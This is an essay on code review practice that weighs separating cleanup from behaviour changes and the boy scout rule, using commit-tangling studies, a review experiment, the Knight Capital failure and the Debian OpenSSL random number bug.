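A developer could swap between the two hats twenty times in an hour and then put everything in one commit, leaving no trace of the separation in the project's history. Kent Beck, the programmer who popularized test-driven development, applies the distinction to pull requests, which other people see. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, he separates structure changes, which alter how the code is arranged, from behaviour changes, which alter what it does, as he did in his book *Tidy First?* He suggests that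 for a week a team should put only one kind of change in each pull request and label it so that reviewers know what to expect.

Beck predicts that pull requests will get smaller, that reviewers will approve structure changes quickly, and that authors will sometimes have to separate structure changes from behaviour changes they have mixed together. He asks readers to report what actually happens.

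Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives similar advice, though as a tip and not as formal policy. It recommends separate changelists for refactoring and changes in behaviour, which helps the author as well as the reviewer. If the new behaviour causes a fault and someone reverts it, any refactoring in the same changelist is reverted too, and the author has to submit it again.

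Beck's rule is looser than the single-purpose norm. In the billing example it requires only two pull requests, one with the three-line fix and one with 446 lines of cleanup. The second would still combine three concerns, since a reviewer could accept the merged tax helper and reject the new variable name.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for keeping the two kinds apart has five premises:

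1. Cleanup should change nothing that users or other programs rely on, so its reviewer asks whether anything changed. One difference is enough to reject it.
2. A fix should change something, so its reviewer asks whether the right thing changed. To answer, she has to know what the program ought to do.
3. Evidence that settles one question may not settle the other. If all the old tests still pass, that supports a refactoring, but a fix needs a test that failed before.
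4. In a mixed diff, the reviewer has to sort the lines before she knows which question to ask about each. If she takes a behaviour change for cleanup, she checks it in the wrong way.
5. Structure changes are usually easier to reverse than behaviour changes, so reviewers should spend most of their attention on behaviour.

The billing example shows how mixing can hide a mistake. Suppose the company can recalculate last month's 10,000 invoices with any version of the code, and that one of the five tax helpers treats refunds differently from the other four. A pull request that only merges the helpers should change no totals, so when the reviewer compares the invoices before and after and sees 12 changed totals, she investigates and finds the error. If the pull request also contains the rounding fix, which correctly changes 3,000 other totals, she sees 3,012 changes. She expected many, so she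 has no particular reason to look at those 12. She could still catch the error by working out every total independently, but that would take much more work.

A separate commit also makes the reindentation easier to check. Git has an option to hide spacing changes in a diff. If a commit only reindents the billing file, the diff is empty with that option on, and the reviewer is done. If all the edits are in one commit, she still has 49 lines to sort.

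Beck's claim about reversal holds for most of the billing work. The developer can rename a variable back at any time, but once the rounding fix is live, customers receive invoices with the new totals, and reverting the code doesn't recall them. Beck says only that structure changes are usually reversible, though. The merged tax helper is easy to split the next day, but much harder to split a year later if twenty other files depend on it by then.

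A label also helps with the half-second delay. The reviewer of a rounding fix might not question its deletion, but if the developer deletes it in a pull request labelled "structure", the reviewer has a reason to ask whether anything depends on it.

The sorting premise is a claim about what reviewers notice, and researchers have tested it in experiments. They have also measured how often programmers mix cleanup with changes in behaviour.

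### How often programmers mix them

A tangled change is a commit or pull request that mixes edits serving different purposes. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) gives the example of a developer who completes a bug fix, a new feature and a cleanup, then commits all three together. Common forms include cleanup mixed with a behaviour change and two bug fixes in one commit.

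Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five Java projects and classified a commit only if they had no doubt about it. Of 3,047 commits that fixed bugs, 298 were tangled, 251 were not, and they couldn't decide about the other 2,498. The true share of tangled bug fixes could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Among the fixes they could classify, 54% were tangled, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the overall share, because a commit is easy to classify as tangled when its message mentions extra cleanup. Almost three-quarters of the tangled commits, including those for other kinds of issue, combined just two tasks.

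Other researchers have reported quite different figures. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (2015), Tao and Kim inspected 453 open-source changes and classified up to 29% as composite, meaning that each mixed several development issues. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues review this study and earlier ones by Nguyen, Kochhar and Mills and their colleagues.

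| Researchers | What they counted | Number | Share tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | Bug-fixing commits | 3,047 | 10% confirmed, 82% undecided |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Bug-fixing commits | 1,296 | 23% |
| Tao and Kim | Changes in open-source projects | 453 | 17% to 29% |
| Kochhar and colleagues | Changes to files in bug-fixing commits | 498 | 28% |
| Mills and colleagues | Changes to files in bug-fixing commits | 2,311 | 32% to 50% |

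The last two rows count files that did not contribute to the fix, and Mills and colleagues count test files among them. A test for a fix belongs with the fix, so their figures overstate the amount of mixing that matters to a reviewer.

Herbold and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual lines. For each of 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, four people marked every changed line as part of the fix, a test, documentation, spacing, refactoring or an unrelated improvement. A label counted if at least three of the four agreed. Only 25% of the 289,904 changed lines belonged to the fix. Tests made up 40% and documentation 14%.

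Changes to production code, which excludes tests and examples, were less mixed. About 49% of the changed lines belonged to the fix and 22% were documentation, mostly comments. Another 7% were changes in spacing, 4% refactoring and less than 1% unrelated improvements. The labellers agreed that 7.8% of the commits had refactoring in production code, while 47% had changes in spacing. Some spacing changes are unavoidable, because a programmer who puts existing lines inside a new condition normally has to indent them.

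Judging by these figures, bug fixes seldom contain much refactoring, but the figures may be too low. The four labellers failed to agree on 14% of the production lines, mostly over whether a line was part of the fix. If all of those lines were cleanup, the share of cleanup would more than double. Herbold and colleagues also left out commits that fixed several bugs, and they drew all their projects from the Apache Software Foundation, which has high standards for its development process.

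Refactoring seems to be much more common in programming work as a whole. *Refactoring Tools* (Murphy-Hill and Black, 2008) uses the term floss refactoring for refactoring done in small amounts during other work, and root-canal refactoring for a separate period of work devoted to little else. It describes floss refactoring as the tactic most programmers prefer. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) examined data from more than 13,000 developers and 3,400 commits. It confirmed that programmers frequently mix refactoring with other changes, and found that commit messages often don't mention the refactoring. Slides from a talk by Murphy-Hill, hosted by Microsoft (2016), report 287 refactorings in a smaller sample of 80 commits by two small teams.

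Floss refactoring is compatible with the two-hats rule as long as the programmer does one thing at a time, but it breaks Beck's rule if she then submits the refactoring and the behaviour changes together. If her commit message doesn't mention the refactoring either, the reviewer has to work out unaided which lines change behaviour.

### When the fix needs the cleanup

Some fixes are hard to write until the programmer has rearranged the code. Fowler calls this work preparatory refactoring and compares it to scraping the walls and taping the edges before painting, which delays the painting but often makes the whole job faster. He recommends refactoring the code into the right shape first and only then adding the new function.

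Suppose the rounding bug were in the tax helper, which exists in five copies. The developer could fix all five, or she could merge them into one and fix that. Merging first takes 40 lines of refactoring, but the fix then touches a single function and she can't miss a copy. She should commit the merged helper with the bug still in it, so that the reviewer can check that the merge changed no invoices and then read the fix in the next commit.

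So a fix that depends on cleanup can still follow the norm, because the programmer can commit the cleanup first. If the reviewer rejects the fix, nobody may want the cleanup either, which is a reason to keep both commits in one pull request, against Beck's rule. If the cleanup is long or useful in its own right, a separate pull request makes more sense.

In the original billing example, none of the cleanup is preparatory, because the three-line fix is just as easy to write with a badly named variable, five tax helpers and uneven indentation. Fowler advises refactoring only when it will save more time later than it takes, so the developer would need some other reason for that cleanup, such as future work on the same file.

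Herzig and Zeller raise a harder case, in which a misleading method name causes a bug. Suppose a method called "total" returns the amount before tax, and a programmer who trusted the name used it on an invoice. Correcting the invoice fixes the bug, and renaming the method to "totalBeforeTax" stops the next programmer from repeating it. They consider such a rename part of the bug fix. They also say that tangled changes in general make sense from a developer's point of view and that nobody should forbid them.

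The rename and the correction share a purpose, but the author can still record them as two commits in one pull request. Separate commits help more when the method has more callers. A reviewer can take in both edits at a glance if there are three callers, but can easily miss the corrected call among 200 renamed ones.

### The cost of splitting and the clutter afterwards

Programmers often notice that they have mixed two kinds of change only when they are about to commit. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) explains why separating them at that point is awkward. Git lets a developer choose which lines to commit first, but it offers only the latest version of each line. If she reindented the billing file and then corrected the rounding, the rounding line has both its new spacing and its new formula, so she has to retype it to commit the fix with the old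 spacing. She can also pick an incomplete set of lines by mistake, such as the start of a function without its end.

Dias and colleagues built EpiceaUntangler, a tool that records every saved edit while a developer works and then proposes how to group the edits into commits. The time between two edits was one of the most useful clues to whether they belonged together. Seven developers used the tool in their daily work for two weeks. Its median success rate was 91%, but the average was 75%, so some of its proposals must have been much worse.

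Other tools try to help the reviewer by recognizing refactorings in a finished diff. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (Someya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading one, RefactoringMiner, on 100 pairs of Java methods that do the same thing in different ways. One pass accounted for 20% of the differences on average. Repeated passes, with some renaming by hand, raised this to 34%. Adding 67 further kinds of edit, applied by hand, raised it to 78%. Some pairs may differ more than code does before and after an ordinary cleanup, so the tool may do better in practice. Even so, a reviewer can't yet count on software to filter out all the harmless changes in a mixed diff.

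Cleanup and changes in behaviour are easiest to separate while writing them, by committing at each switch from one to the other. But this interrupts the developer's work, and Dias and colleagues think that even disciplined programmers will sometimes have to split their edits afterwards. Beck accepts that a programmer may have to recode a jumbled change from scratch. This would take a few minutes for the billing fix, but could take days for a week of mixed work across thirty files. In that case the developer might do better to open one large pull request and describe the mixture in it.

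Separate commits also make the history longer, and some of them record steps that soon stop mattering to a reader. Chen and Hayashi (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, examined refactorings in 32 open-source Java projects. For every 100 refactorings, there were about ten that a detector could find in a single commit but not after that commit was combined with its neighbours. In one case a developer moved two expressions into named variables, and the next commit moved them back.

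Squash merging removes such steps, but it also combines cleanup with a fix if both are in one pull request. Teams that squash therefore have a practical reason to follow Beck's rule.

### Does mixing make reviews worse?

The best evidence on reviewers comes from a controlled experiment, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019). Its 28 volunteers were 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of 14, balanced for experience and for knowledge of the program, a Java version of an arcade game about 3,000 lines long. Everyone first added three features to the game to get used to the code.

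Each participant then reviewed the same two changes on GitHub. One was a refactoring that moved a method's logic from the enemy classes to their parent class, and the other added artificial intelligence for one enemy. Together they covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three deliberate defects. One group received both changes as a single commit in one pull request, while the other received a separate pull request for each change.

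| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible per group | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |
| Median time to find a first defect | 304 seconds | 297 seconds | 0.79 |
| Median further time to find a second | 222 seconds | 375 seconds | 0.17 |

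The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting the changes had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Only the difference in false alarms, which are comments that report a defect in correct code, is significant. For example, one reviewer of the mixed pull request complained that only one class used a certain method, when others in the same family used it too.

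The two groups did equally well on a short questionnaire about the purpose of the changes. They also gave similar answers about whether the code was correct, easy to follow, easy to navigate and clear in its purpose. Reviewers of the separate pull requests were more likely to say that the work was logically separated and well structured, and less likely to say that it covered too many features, but these answers mainly show that they noticed the split. In the screen recordings, these reviewers also opened more related files to understand the context, which di Biase and colleagues think explains their lower number of false alarms.

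The experiment found no evidence that reviewers miss more defects in a mixed change. The group with the mixed pull request found three more defects than the other group, though that difference could easily be chance. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from splitting. With 14 people in each group, a standard calculation suggests that it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 defects per reviewer or more, and the average reviewer found 1.3.

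The result for false alarms is also less certain than it looks. The table contains six comparisons, and if splitting had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in four. Di Biase and colleagues chose not to correct for this. The evidence therefore seems too weak to support their conclusion that separating such changes should be a best practice. They also expect splitting to take authors little effort, but they didn't measure this.

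Di Biase and colleagues summarize an earlier user study by Tao and Kim and describe it as preliminary. Students completed review tasks with and without Tao and Kim's automatic partitioning method. They completed the tasks more correctly when the changes were separate, and took about the same time. Microsoft's *ClusterChanges* tool also splits changes automatically, and its developers evaluated it with users in *Helping developers help themselves*. According to di Biase and colleagues, the developers found that splitting was associated with better understanding.

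| Question | Tao and Kim | di Biase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers do the task better with separate changes? | Yes | No detectable difference in defects found, but fewer false alarms |
| Did they finish sooner? | No, about the same time | No detectable difference |

Splitting a change didn't save much time in a single review in either experiment. Their results on accuracy differ, but they also measured different things. Tao and Kim tested the groups that their software produced, whereas di Biase and colleagues separated the changes by hand.

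It is also unclear whether separating refactoring from new behaviour is what helps. Reviewers may raise fewer false alarms because they read about 50 lines at a time instead of 100. To find out, researchers would need a third group that reviewed two pull requests of equal size, each mixing refactoring and new behaviour.

We can't infer much from this about the 449-line billing diff, where 400 lines of reindentation surround a three-line fix. The experiment's mixed pull request was much shorter, and its reviewers had no time limit.

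Di Biase and colleagues suggest that mixing cleanup with changes in behaviour may do more harm to reviewers who handle many changes a day, or who know the code well enough to be surprised by an unexpected edit, but they did not test either case. Their experiment also ended with the review, so it did not measure how much separate commits help when someone later has to revert the fix and keep the cleanup.

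## The boy scout rule and the case for cleaning as you go

Under the boy scout rule, a programmer does a little unrequested cleanup every time she works on a file. The case for it rests on claims about how code ages, and researchers have checked some of them against the histories of real projects.

### From a farewell letter to *Clean Code*

Robert Baden-Powell, the founder of the Scout movement, died on 8 January 1941 and left a letter to all Scouts among his papers. In *Baden-Powell's Last Message*, he told them that happiness comes from making other people happy, and asked them to "try and leave this world a little better than you found it". The letter is about how to live and doesn't mention campsites. A newspaper report from that week, archived in Papers Past as *Last Messages of Chief Scout*, quotes the advice on happiness but omits the sentence about leaving the world better.

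Robert C. Martin applied the boy scout rule to programming in his book *Clean Code* (2008). He credits the Boy Scouts of America with the rule "leave the campground cleaner than you found it", and argues that code couldn't rot if everyone checked it in a little cleaner than they had checked it out. A programmer might rename one variable, break up one function that is slightly too long, or remove one small piece of duplication. Martin also presents continuous improvement as part of being a professional. Moserware's blog post *boy scout check ins* (October 2008) quotes the passage.

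Martin returned to the rule in his two-page chapter for the collection that Henney edited, *97 Things Every Programmer Should Know* (2010). There he calls Baden-Powell's sentence the original form of the rule, and he is more exact about what he wants:

- Any code that the programmer adds to a module must be clean.
- She must also clean up at least one other thing before she checks the module in.
- It doesn't matter who wrote the code she cleans up, or how small the improvement is.

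The boy scout rule requires a programmer to improve the module, though not to make it perfect, and sets no limit on how much she cleans up. Martin's examples range from giving one variable a better name to breaking a circular dependency, in which two parts of a program each need the other, and that can be a long job.

The claim that code couldn't rot rests on arithmetic. If the billing file has 20 problems, and every visit removes one and adds none, the file is clean after 20 visits. The arithmetic fails if new code or the cleanup adds problems, and it doesn't apply to files that nobody opens.

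Martin doesn't discuss whether the extra cleanup should have its own commit. Moserware thinks it should, in a "boy scout check-in" that takes a few minutes and contains no bug fix or feature. Moserware also warns that programmers can undo each other's improvements. In Java, a programmer can mark a variable "final" so that its value never changes. *Code Complete* recommends doing this wherever possible, while Martin, in *Clean Code*, deletes most of these marks as clutter. Two colleagues who had each read one of the books could follow the boy scout rule at every check-in and keep adding and removing the same marks.

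### Similar rules with different triggers

Martin Fowler uses the term opportunistic refactoring for refactoring done during other work, as the need is noticed. In *Opportunistic Refactoring*, Fowler (2011) wants anyone who sees unclear code to fix it right away, or at least within a few minutes. He connects this with the boy scout rule, which he calls the camp site rule. Robert Martin's version asks programmers to improve the module they have checked out, but Fowler also wants them to fix problems right away in quite different parts of the code base.

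Fowler also warns that one repair leads to another and a programmer can lose a day that way, so she should leave the code better than she found it and let the rest wait for another visit. If the code has few tests, she can add one or two, or introduce a deliberate error to see whether the existing tests catch it. If she is in the middle of something else, she should make a note and come back the same day.

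In his later slides on refactoring, Fowler distinguishes two kinds of opportunistic refactoring by what prompts them. Litter-pickup refactoring starts when a programmer comes across code that is plainly bad. Comprehension refactoring starts when she has had to work out what some code does, and she then makes the code clearer so that nobody has to work it out again. Code that needs this kind of refactoring isn't necessarily bad, since an author often can't tell what will puzzle a reader.

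The programmer Jeffries has a narrower rule. He compares a code base to a field that starts out well mown and slowly fills with thickets. Programmers in a hurry walk around the thickets, which slows them down, so they hurry more and leave more thickets behind. He advises programmers to clear a path through some of the thickets in the way of the next feature, so that they improve only the code they are working on.

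In the billing example, the developer has her three-line rounding fix and four other things she has noticed. Each rule would have her do something different:

| Rule | What prompts the cleanup | What she does besides the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's boy scout rule | Checking in the billing file | At least one cleanup; renaming "d2" is enough |
| Fowler's litter-pickup refactoring | Seeing bad code | Renames "d2" now; merges the five tax helpers the same day or makes a note; reindents the file if a tool can do it in one step |
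| Fowler's comprehension refactoring | Having to work out what code does | Renames "d2" if its meaning puzzled her |
| Jeffries's rule | Needing that code for the current task | Perhaps renames "d2", which is in the function she is fixing; leaves the other four files alone |

Martin's minimum gives a diff of 9 lines, and thorough litter-pickup gives all 449. None of the rules requires her to delete the half-second delay, because she doesn't know whether it is litter. But if she asks a colleague and learns that the payment service needs the pause, she can apply comprehension refactoring by moving the line into a function called "waitForPaymentService", so the next reader won't have to ask.

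### Does code decay?

Martin, Fowler and Jeffries argue from similar premises. Code gets worse unless someone maintains it, and programmers rarely get time for a big cleanup later. Small repairs take little effort while the code is fresh in the programmer's mind, and they help most in the code that people work in most often.

The best-known study of decay is about code smells, symptoms of poor design such as a class that does most of a system's work. In *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues ran a detector for five kinds of smell over the histories of 200 open-source projects, almost 580,000 commits. Most smells were introduced in the commit that created the file rather than in later changes.

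Much of the bad code in these projects was bad when it was first written, rather than clean code that got worse over time. The part of Martin's rule about adding only clean code may therefore matter more than the part about cleaning up one other thing.

Whether a whole system decays depends on how one measures it. Technical debt is a metaphor for the extra maintenance work that shortcuts cause later. SonarQube, a program that checks code against a list of rules, estimates this debt as the minutes needed to fix every violation. In an earlier study of 66 Java projects at the Apache Software Foundation over five years, Digkas and colleagues found that total debt rose significantly but debt per line fell in many projects.

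In *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?*, Digkas, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2020) compared the technical debt per line, or density, of newly added methods with that of the surrounding system, across 56,890 commits in 27 Apache projects. The new methods had lower density in 61% to 86% of the revisions, depending on the project.

A made-up system shows how this lowers the density. It has 10,000 lines and 5,000 minutes of debt, and programmers add 1,000 lines with 200 minutes of debt:

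- Before: 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.50 minutes per line
- After: (5,000 + 200) / (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.47 minutes per line

To reach 0.47 by cleaning the old code alone, they would have to remove about 270 minutes of debt, which is more than fifty repairs of five minutes each. Adding new code is therefore an effective way to lower the average. But total debt has risen by 200 minutes, and the old files are as messy as before.

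Digkas and colleagues cite the boy scout rule in support of this strategy, but they read it as checking in code that is cleaner than the existing average. Martin also asks the programmer to improve something that was already there. Digkas and colleagues' result on edits to existing code is closer to his concern. In most projects, both increases and decreases in the system's density were more strongly associated with changes to existing methods than with new or deleted ones. They stress that these associations don't show what caused the improvement.

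They also checked whether a project's policies made a difference. New code was cleaner than old code slightly more often in the 16 projects with written guidelines on code quality than in the 11 without, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09), so a written rule alone may not change much. In the nine projects whose board meetings regularly discussed quality, the share of cleaner commits was five percentage points higher on average, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05).

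### Does cleanup happen later?

Jeffries argues that a team that puts off cleanup will probably never get to it. Asking for time to refactor means asking to fix what the team itself did badly, and managers often refuse. Even when they agree, the time is never enough to undo many weeks of neglect. Fowler gives a similar warning about putting off repairs.

The numbers are consistent with this. Tufano and colleagues found that 80% of smells stayed in the code. Of the 20% that were removed, only 9% were removed as a direct result of refactoring, or about 2% of all smells. *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells* cites a similarly low figure from Bavota and colleagues, who found that intentional refactoring removed only 7% of smells.

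Smells can also disappear for other reasons. *Android Code Smells* (2020) reports that 79% of the smells in a set of Android apps went away over time, but only 19% of the people who removed them described the removal as intentional refactoring. Digkas and colleagues report that most of the smells that disappeared from the projects Chatzigeorgiou and Manakos studied did so as a side effect of ordinary maintenance, such as deleting code.

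The low figures may have causes other than a lack of time. Tufano and colleagues mention that developers may not see the smells as harmful, may think removing them takes too much effort, or may lack good tools. In Yamashita and Moonen's survey of 85 developers, a third knew little or nothing about code smells.

The figures also count every refactoring, whether planned or done in passing, so they are a problem for the boy scout rule too. Murphy-Hill and his colleagues found that programmers often refactor during other work, yet the large smells mostly stay. Perhaps small repairs fix only small problems. Renaming "d2" makes the billing function easier to read, but this kind of smell detector wouldn't detect the change, and renaming variables doesn't fix a class that does too much.

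In 2009, Google tried the opposite of cleaning as you go by asking engineers across the company to spend a week on warnings from a program that checks code for likely mistakes. Digkas and colleagues report that the engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings, although almost half of those they reviewed led to a bug report. This supports Jeffries's point that a big cleanup is disappointing even when a team gets the time for it.

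### Fresh and frequently visited code

The claim that repairs are easier while the code is fresh in a developer's mind comes mostly from experience. Fowler credits Ward Cunningham, another early advocate of refactoring, with the reasoning that a developer who works out what a piece of code does will lose that understanding unless she writes it into the code. The billing developer, who now knows that "d2" is the due date, can rename it in a minute. In six months she would have to work out its meaning again.

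Developers at Google considered 74% of the problems that a tool reported at compile time, while they were still working on the code, to be real, compared with 21% of those reported in code that was already checked in. But the 74% figure concerns code that the developer is writing, and the boy scout rule mainly adds a duty to clean up code that somebody else wrote long ago. The developer may have read only the few lines she needed, so the rest of the file may not be fresh in her mind.

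The value of a cleanup also depends on how often people read the code. Suppose, for illustration, that a rename takes five minutes, including review, and saves each later reader one minute. The rename saves as much time as it took after five weeks if someone opens the file weekly, but only after five years if someone opens it once a year. Fowler and Jeffries both rely on this, since a team that cleans wherever it works will spend most of its cleanup effort on the code it uses most.

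This argument gives more support to Martin's and Jeffries's rules, which apply only to code the programmer already has a reason to visit, than to Fowler's advice to fix a problem in a distant part of the code base, where the programmer may be the only visitor that year. In the billing example, it supports the rename more strongly than merging the tax helper across four files the programmer otherwise had no reason to open. That merge needs a different justification, such as an expected change in the tax rules.

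This argument assumes that cleanup makes later work quicker, and the evidence for that is mixed. Digkas and colleagues summarize a controlled experiment by Wilking and colleagues, who timed programmers on fixing errors and adding requirements and found no direct benefit from refactoring. Chavez and colleagues examined more than 29,000 refactorings in 23 projects and found that about 65% improved measures of the code's internal quality, while the rest left them unchanged. But *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells* (2022) also cites a study by Cedrim and colleagues in which a third of refactorings introduced new smells, most of which nobody ever removed. If that is typical, cleaning as you go will often fail to take the billing file from 20 problems to none.

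### Knight Capital

Programmers often cite the 2012 failure of Knight Capital as a warning about neglected code. Knight was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in place, where other code could still call it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

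In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders.

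The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. While trying to stop the trades, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

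The case supports the view that unused code can become dangerous while nobody touches it. Power Peg worked in 2003, and it broke because the code around it changed. If anyone had deleted it in the next nine years, the flag would have had no old code to activate. Knight's engineers had a good opportunity to delete it in 2005, when they were working on its counter.

However, the failure happened during a cleanup. The release that went wrong was supposed to delete Power Peg and add a new feature that used the same flag. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in a separate, earlier release, the technicians would have had to miss the same server twice for the old code to run. The case is therefore at least as good an argument for separating cleanup from changes in behaviour as it is for cleaning up. The 2005 edit is also a warning, because it rearranged old code and nobody fully tested the result.

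The SEC mostly blamed Knight's controls. It said that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the losses, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. The 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg that Knight's systems sent staff before the market opened might also have helped, but nobody acted on them. The SEC did fault Knight for leaving unused code on its servers without safeguards against accidental activation, but that is different from saying engineers have a duty to tidy up.

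Martin's rule also probably wouldn't have led anyone to delete Power Peg. An engineer who opened the router's code in 2005 could have satisfied the rule by renaming a variable. To delete Power Peg, she would first have had to find out whether anything still depended on it, as with the half-second delay in the billing file. Because the rule accepts any improvement, however small, engineers can easily choose the rename every time.

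## The case against cleaning code you were not asked to change

The boy scout rule assumes that a programmer can recognize what needs cleaning and that the cleanup won't change how the program works. Critics of unrequested cleanup doubt both assumptions and point out that the burden often falls on other people.

### Code with an unwritten reason

Some code looks pointless only because nobody wrote down the reason for it. Programmers call the rule against deleting such code Chesterton's fence, after a passage in G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929), reproduced on the web page *Chesterton's fence*. Chesterton imagines a fence across a road and a reformer who says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once he can explain what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

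The rule allows people to remove old things, but only after they find out what those things are for. In the billing example, the half-second delay is the fence, and the developer may not delete it just because it looks useless. But if she learns that the delay gave the payment service time to register each invoice, and that the company replaced that service last year, she can delete the line, because she knows why it was there and why the reason no longer holds.

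Sometimes nobody knows why the delay is there. The author may have left the company, and the commit message may be only "fix". If the developer applies the rule literally, the delay stays forever, and over the years the code base accumulates lines that nobody dares to touch. Keeping them has risks too, as Knight Capital found with Power Peg. The developer can instead treat the deletion as a behaviour change by putting it in its own commit, warning the people who run the connected systems, releasing it separately and reverting it if something fails.

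The objection doesn't apply to code she understands. She knows that "d2" holds the due date, so Chesterton's rule gives her no reason to keep the name.

### The Debian OpenSSL case

In 2006, a programmer deleted a line of security code he didn't understand, after asking whether he could, and nobody noticed the damage for almost two years.

Debian distributes a version of Linux together with thousands of other programs. One of them is OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use, and Debian's maintainers sometimes edit their own copy of it. According to Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), an entry in the project's bug log, a user asked on 19 April 2006 for a change to OpenSSL's random number generator because it set off warnings in Valgrind, a tool that checks how a running program uses memory. Valgrind warns when a result depends on memory that the program never filled, which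 is usually a sign of a bug. OpenSSL set off so many of these warnings that it made it harder for programmers to find bugs in their own code.

The generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data. One function adds data to the pool, and another uses the pool to produce random bytes, for example to make a secret key. Both functions contained the same line:

```
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

The line mixes the contents of "buf", a stretch of memory, into the pool. In the first function, "buf" holds the new unpredictable data, so the function achieves nothing without this line. In the second, "buf" will receive the random bytes, and until then it holds whatever was left in memory. Mixing this in was harmless and perhaps slightly useful, but it caused many of the warnings.

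On 1 May the Debian maintainer wrote to openssl-dev, an OpenSSL mailing list. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange. The maintainer quoted both lines with their line numbers but didn't name the functions they came from. He thought the best option was to remove both, but said he had no idea how this would affect the generator, except that the pool might receive less unpredictable data. The first reply, from an openssl.org address, favoured removing the lines if that helped with debugging, and the second also favoured removing them. Neither reply explained what the first line did.

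The maintainer then disabled both lines. Debian's bug log records the request as fixed on 14 May 2006, in version 0.9.8b-1. Debian's security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), lists a later version, uploaded on 17 September 2006, as the first vulnerable one.

After the change, new data no longer reached the pool. Only the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, still varied. According to Debian, this left 32,767 possible sequences of random numbers on each of three types of processor, or 98,301 in total. An attacker could generate every possible key of a given type and size in advance and try them one by one.

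Luciano Bello discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. Users had to replace the keys they used to log in to other computers, the certificates that identify websites, and several other kinds of key. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) reports that Debian also reset all the passwords on its own machines. Some computers that had never run Debian were at risk too, because users had copied weak keys to them.

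### Why the change looked safe

OpenSSL's developers had already made the second line optional so that they could switch it off when they used Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind. The first line was identical, so it seemed optional too. Cox adds that someone who reported the warnings to Debian had proposed a correct fix. But the warnings came from several places that all called the same function, so the maintainer reasoned that the fault must be in that function.

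Testing wouldn't have helped much either, because each sequence still looked random and the problem showed only when someone compared sequences from many processes. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught it. The mistake was also easy to miss in a diff. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, says he overlooked it when he first read the patch, although he used to handle vulnerability responses for RSA's security software.

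Lefort (2008) points out in *something obvious* that the function for adding data no longer made any real use of the data it received. This was the one visible clue, and a reviewer could have noticed it by reading the whole function, but it is much harder to see in a few lines of diff.

Ben Laurie, an OpenSSL developer, blamed Debian, and in *The perils of security tools* (Laurie, 2008) he called the case an example of "blindly fixing" what a tool reports. His maxim is never to fix a bug you don't understand (reposted on the mailing list Linux-Ottawa, 2008). The blog post *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* (2008) objects that people often think they understand code when they don't. The Debian maintainer knew he didn't understand the code, and asked on the openssl-dev mailing list. According to the Linux news site LWN, Laurie replied that this was the wrong list. A reader of Cox's article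 also argued that the first reply to the maintainer approved the removal only for debugging, and Cox accepted that reading as possible.

Chesterton's rule would have been more useful here than Laurie's maxim because it requires an explanation, not just a feeling of understanding or someone's permission. The maintainer had something close to permission. But to explain the first line, he or the person who replied would have had to look at the surrounding function, and would probably have seen the problem.

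The Debian OpenSSL case is weaker evidence against unrequested cleanup than it may seem, because a user had asked for the change. The edit was also small and people discussed it on its own, so the mistake wasn't hidden among other edits. It mainly lacked a proper review by someone who knew the code, which Cox thinks would probably have caught the error. He was also surprised that Debian didn't try to get the patch into OpenSSL, which could have prompted such a review.

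The cleanup had a good purpose, since programmers can't find real errors with a tool that floods them with false ones. Removing only the second line would have safely eliminated many of the warnings. A Debian patch file from 2010 still leaves that line out, and by then OpenSSL's code had a comment explaining it.

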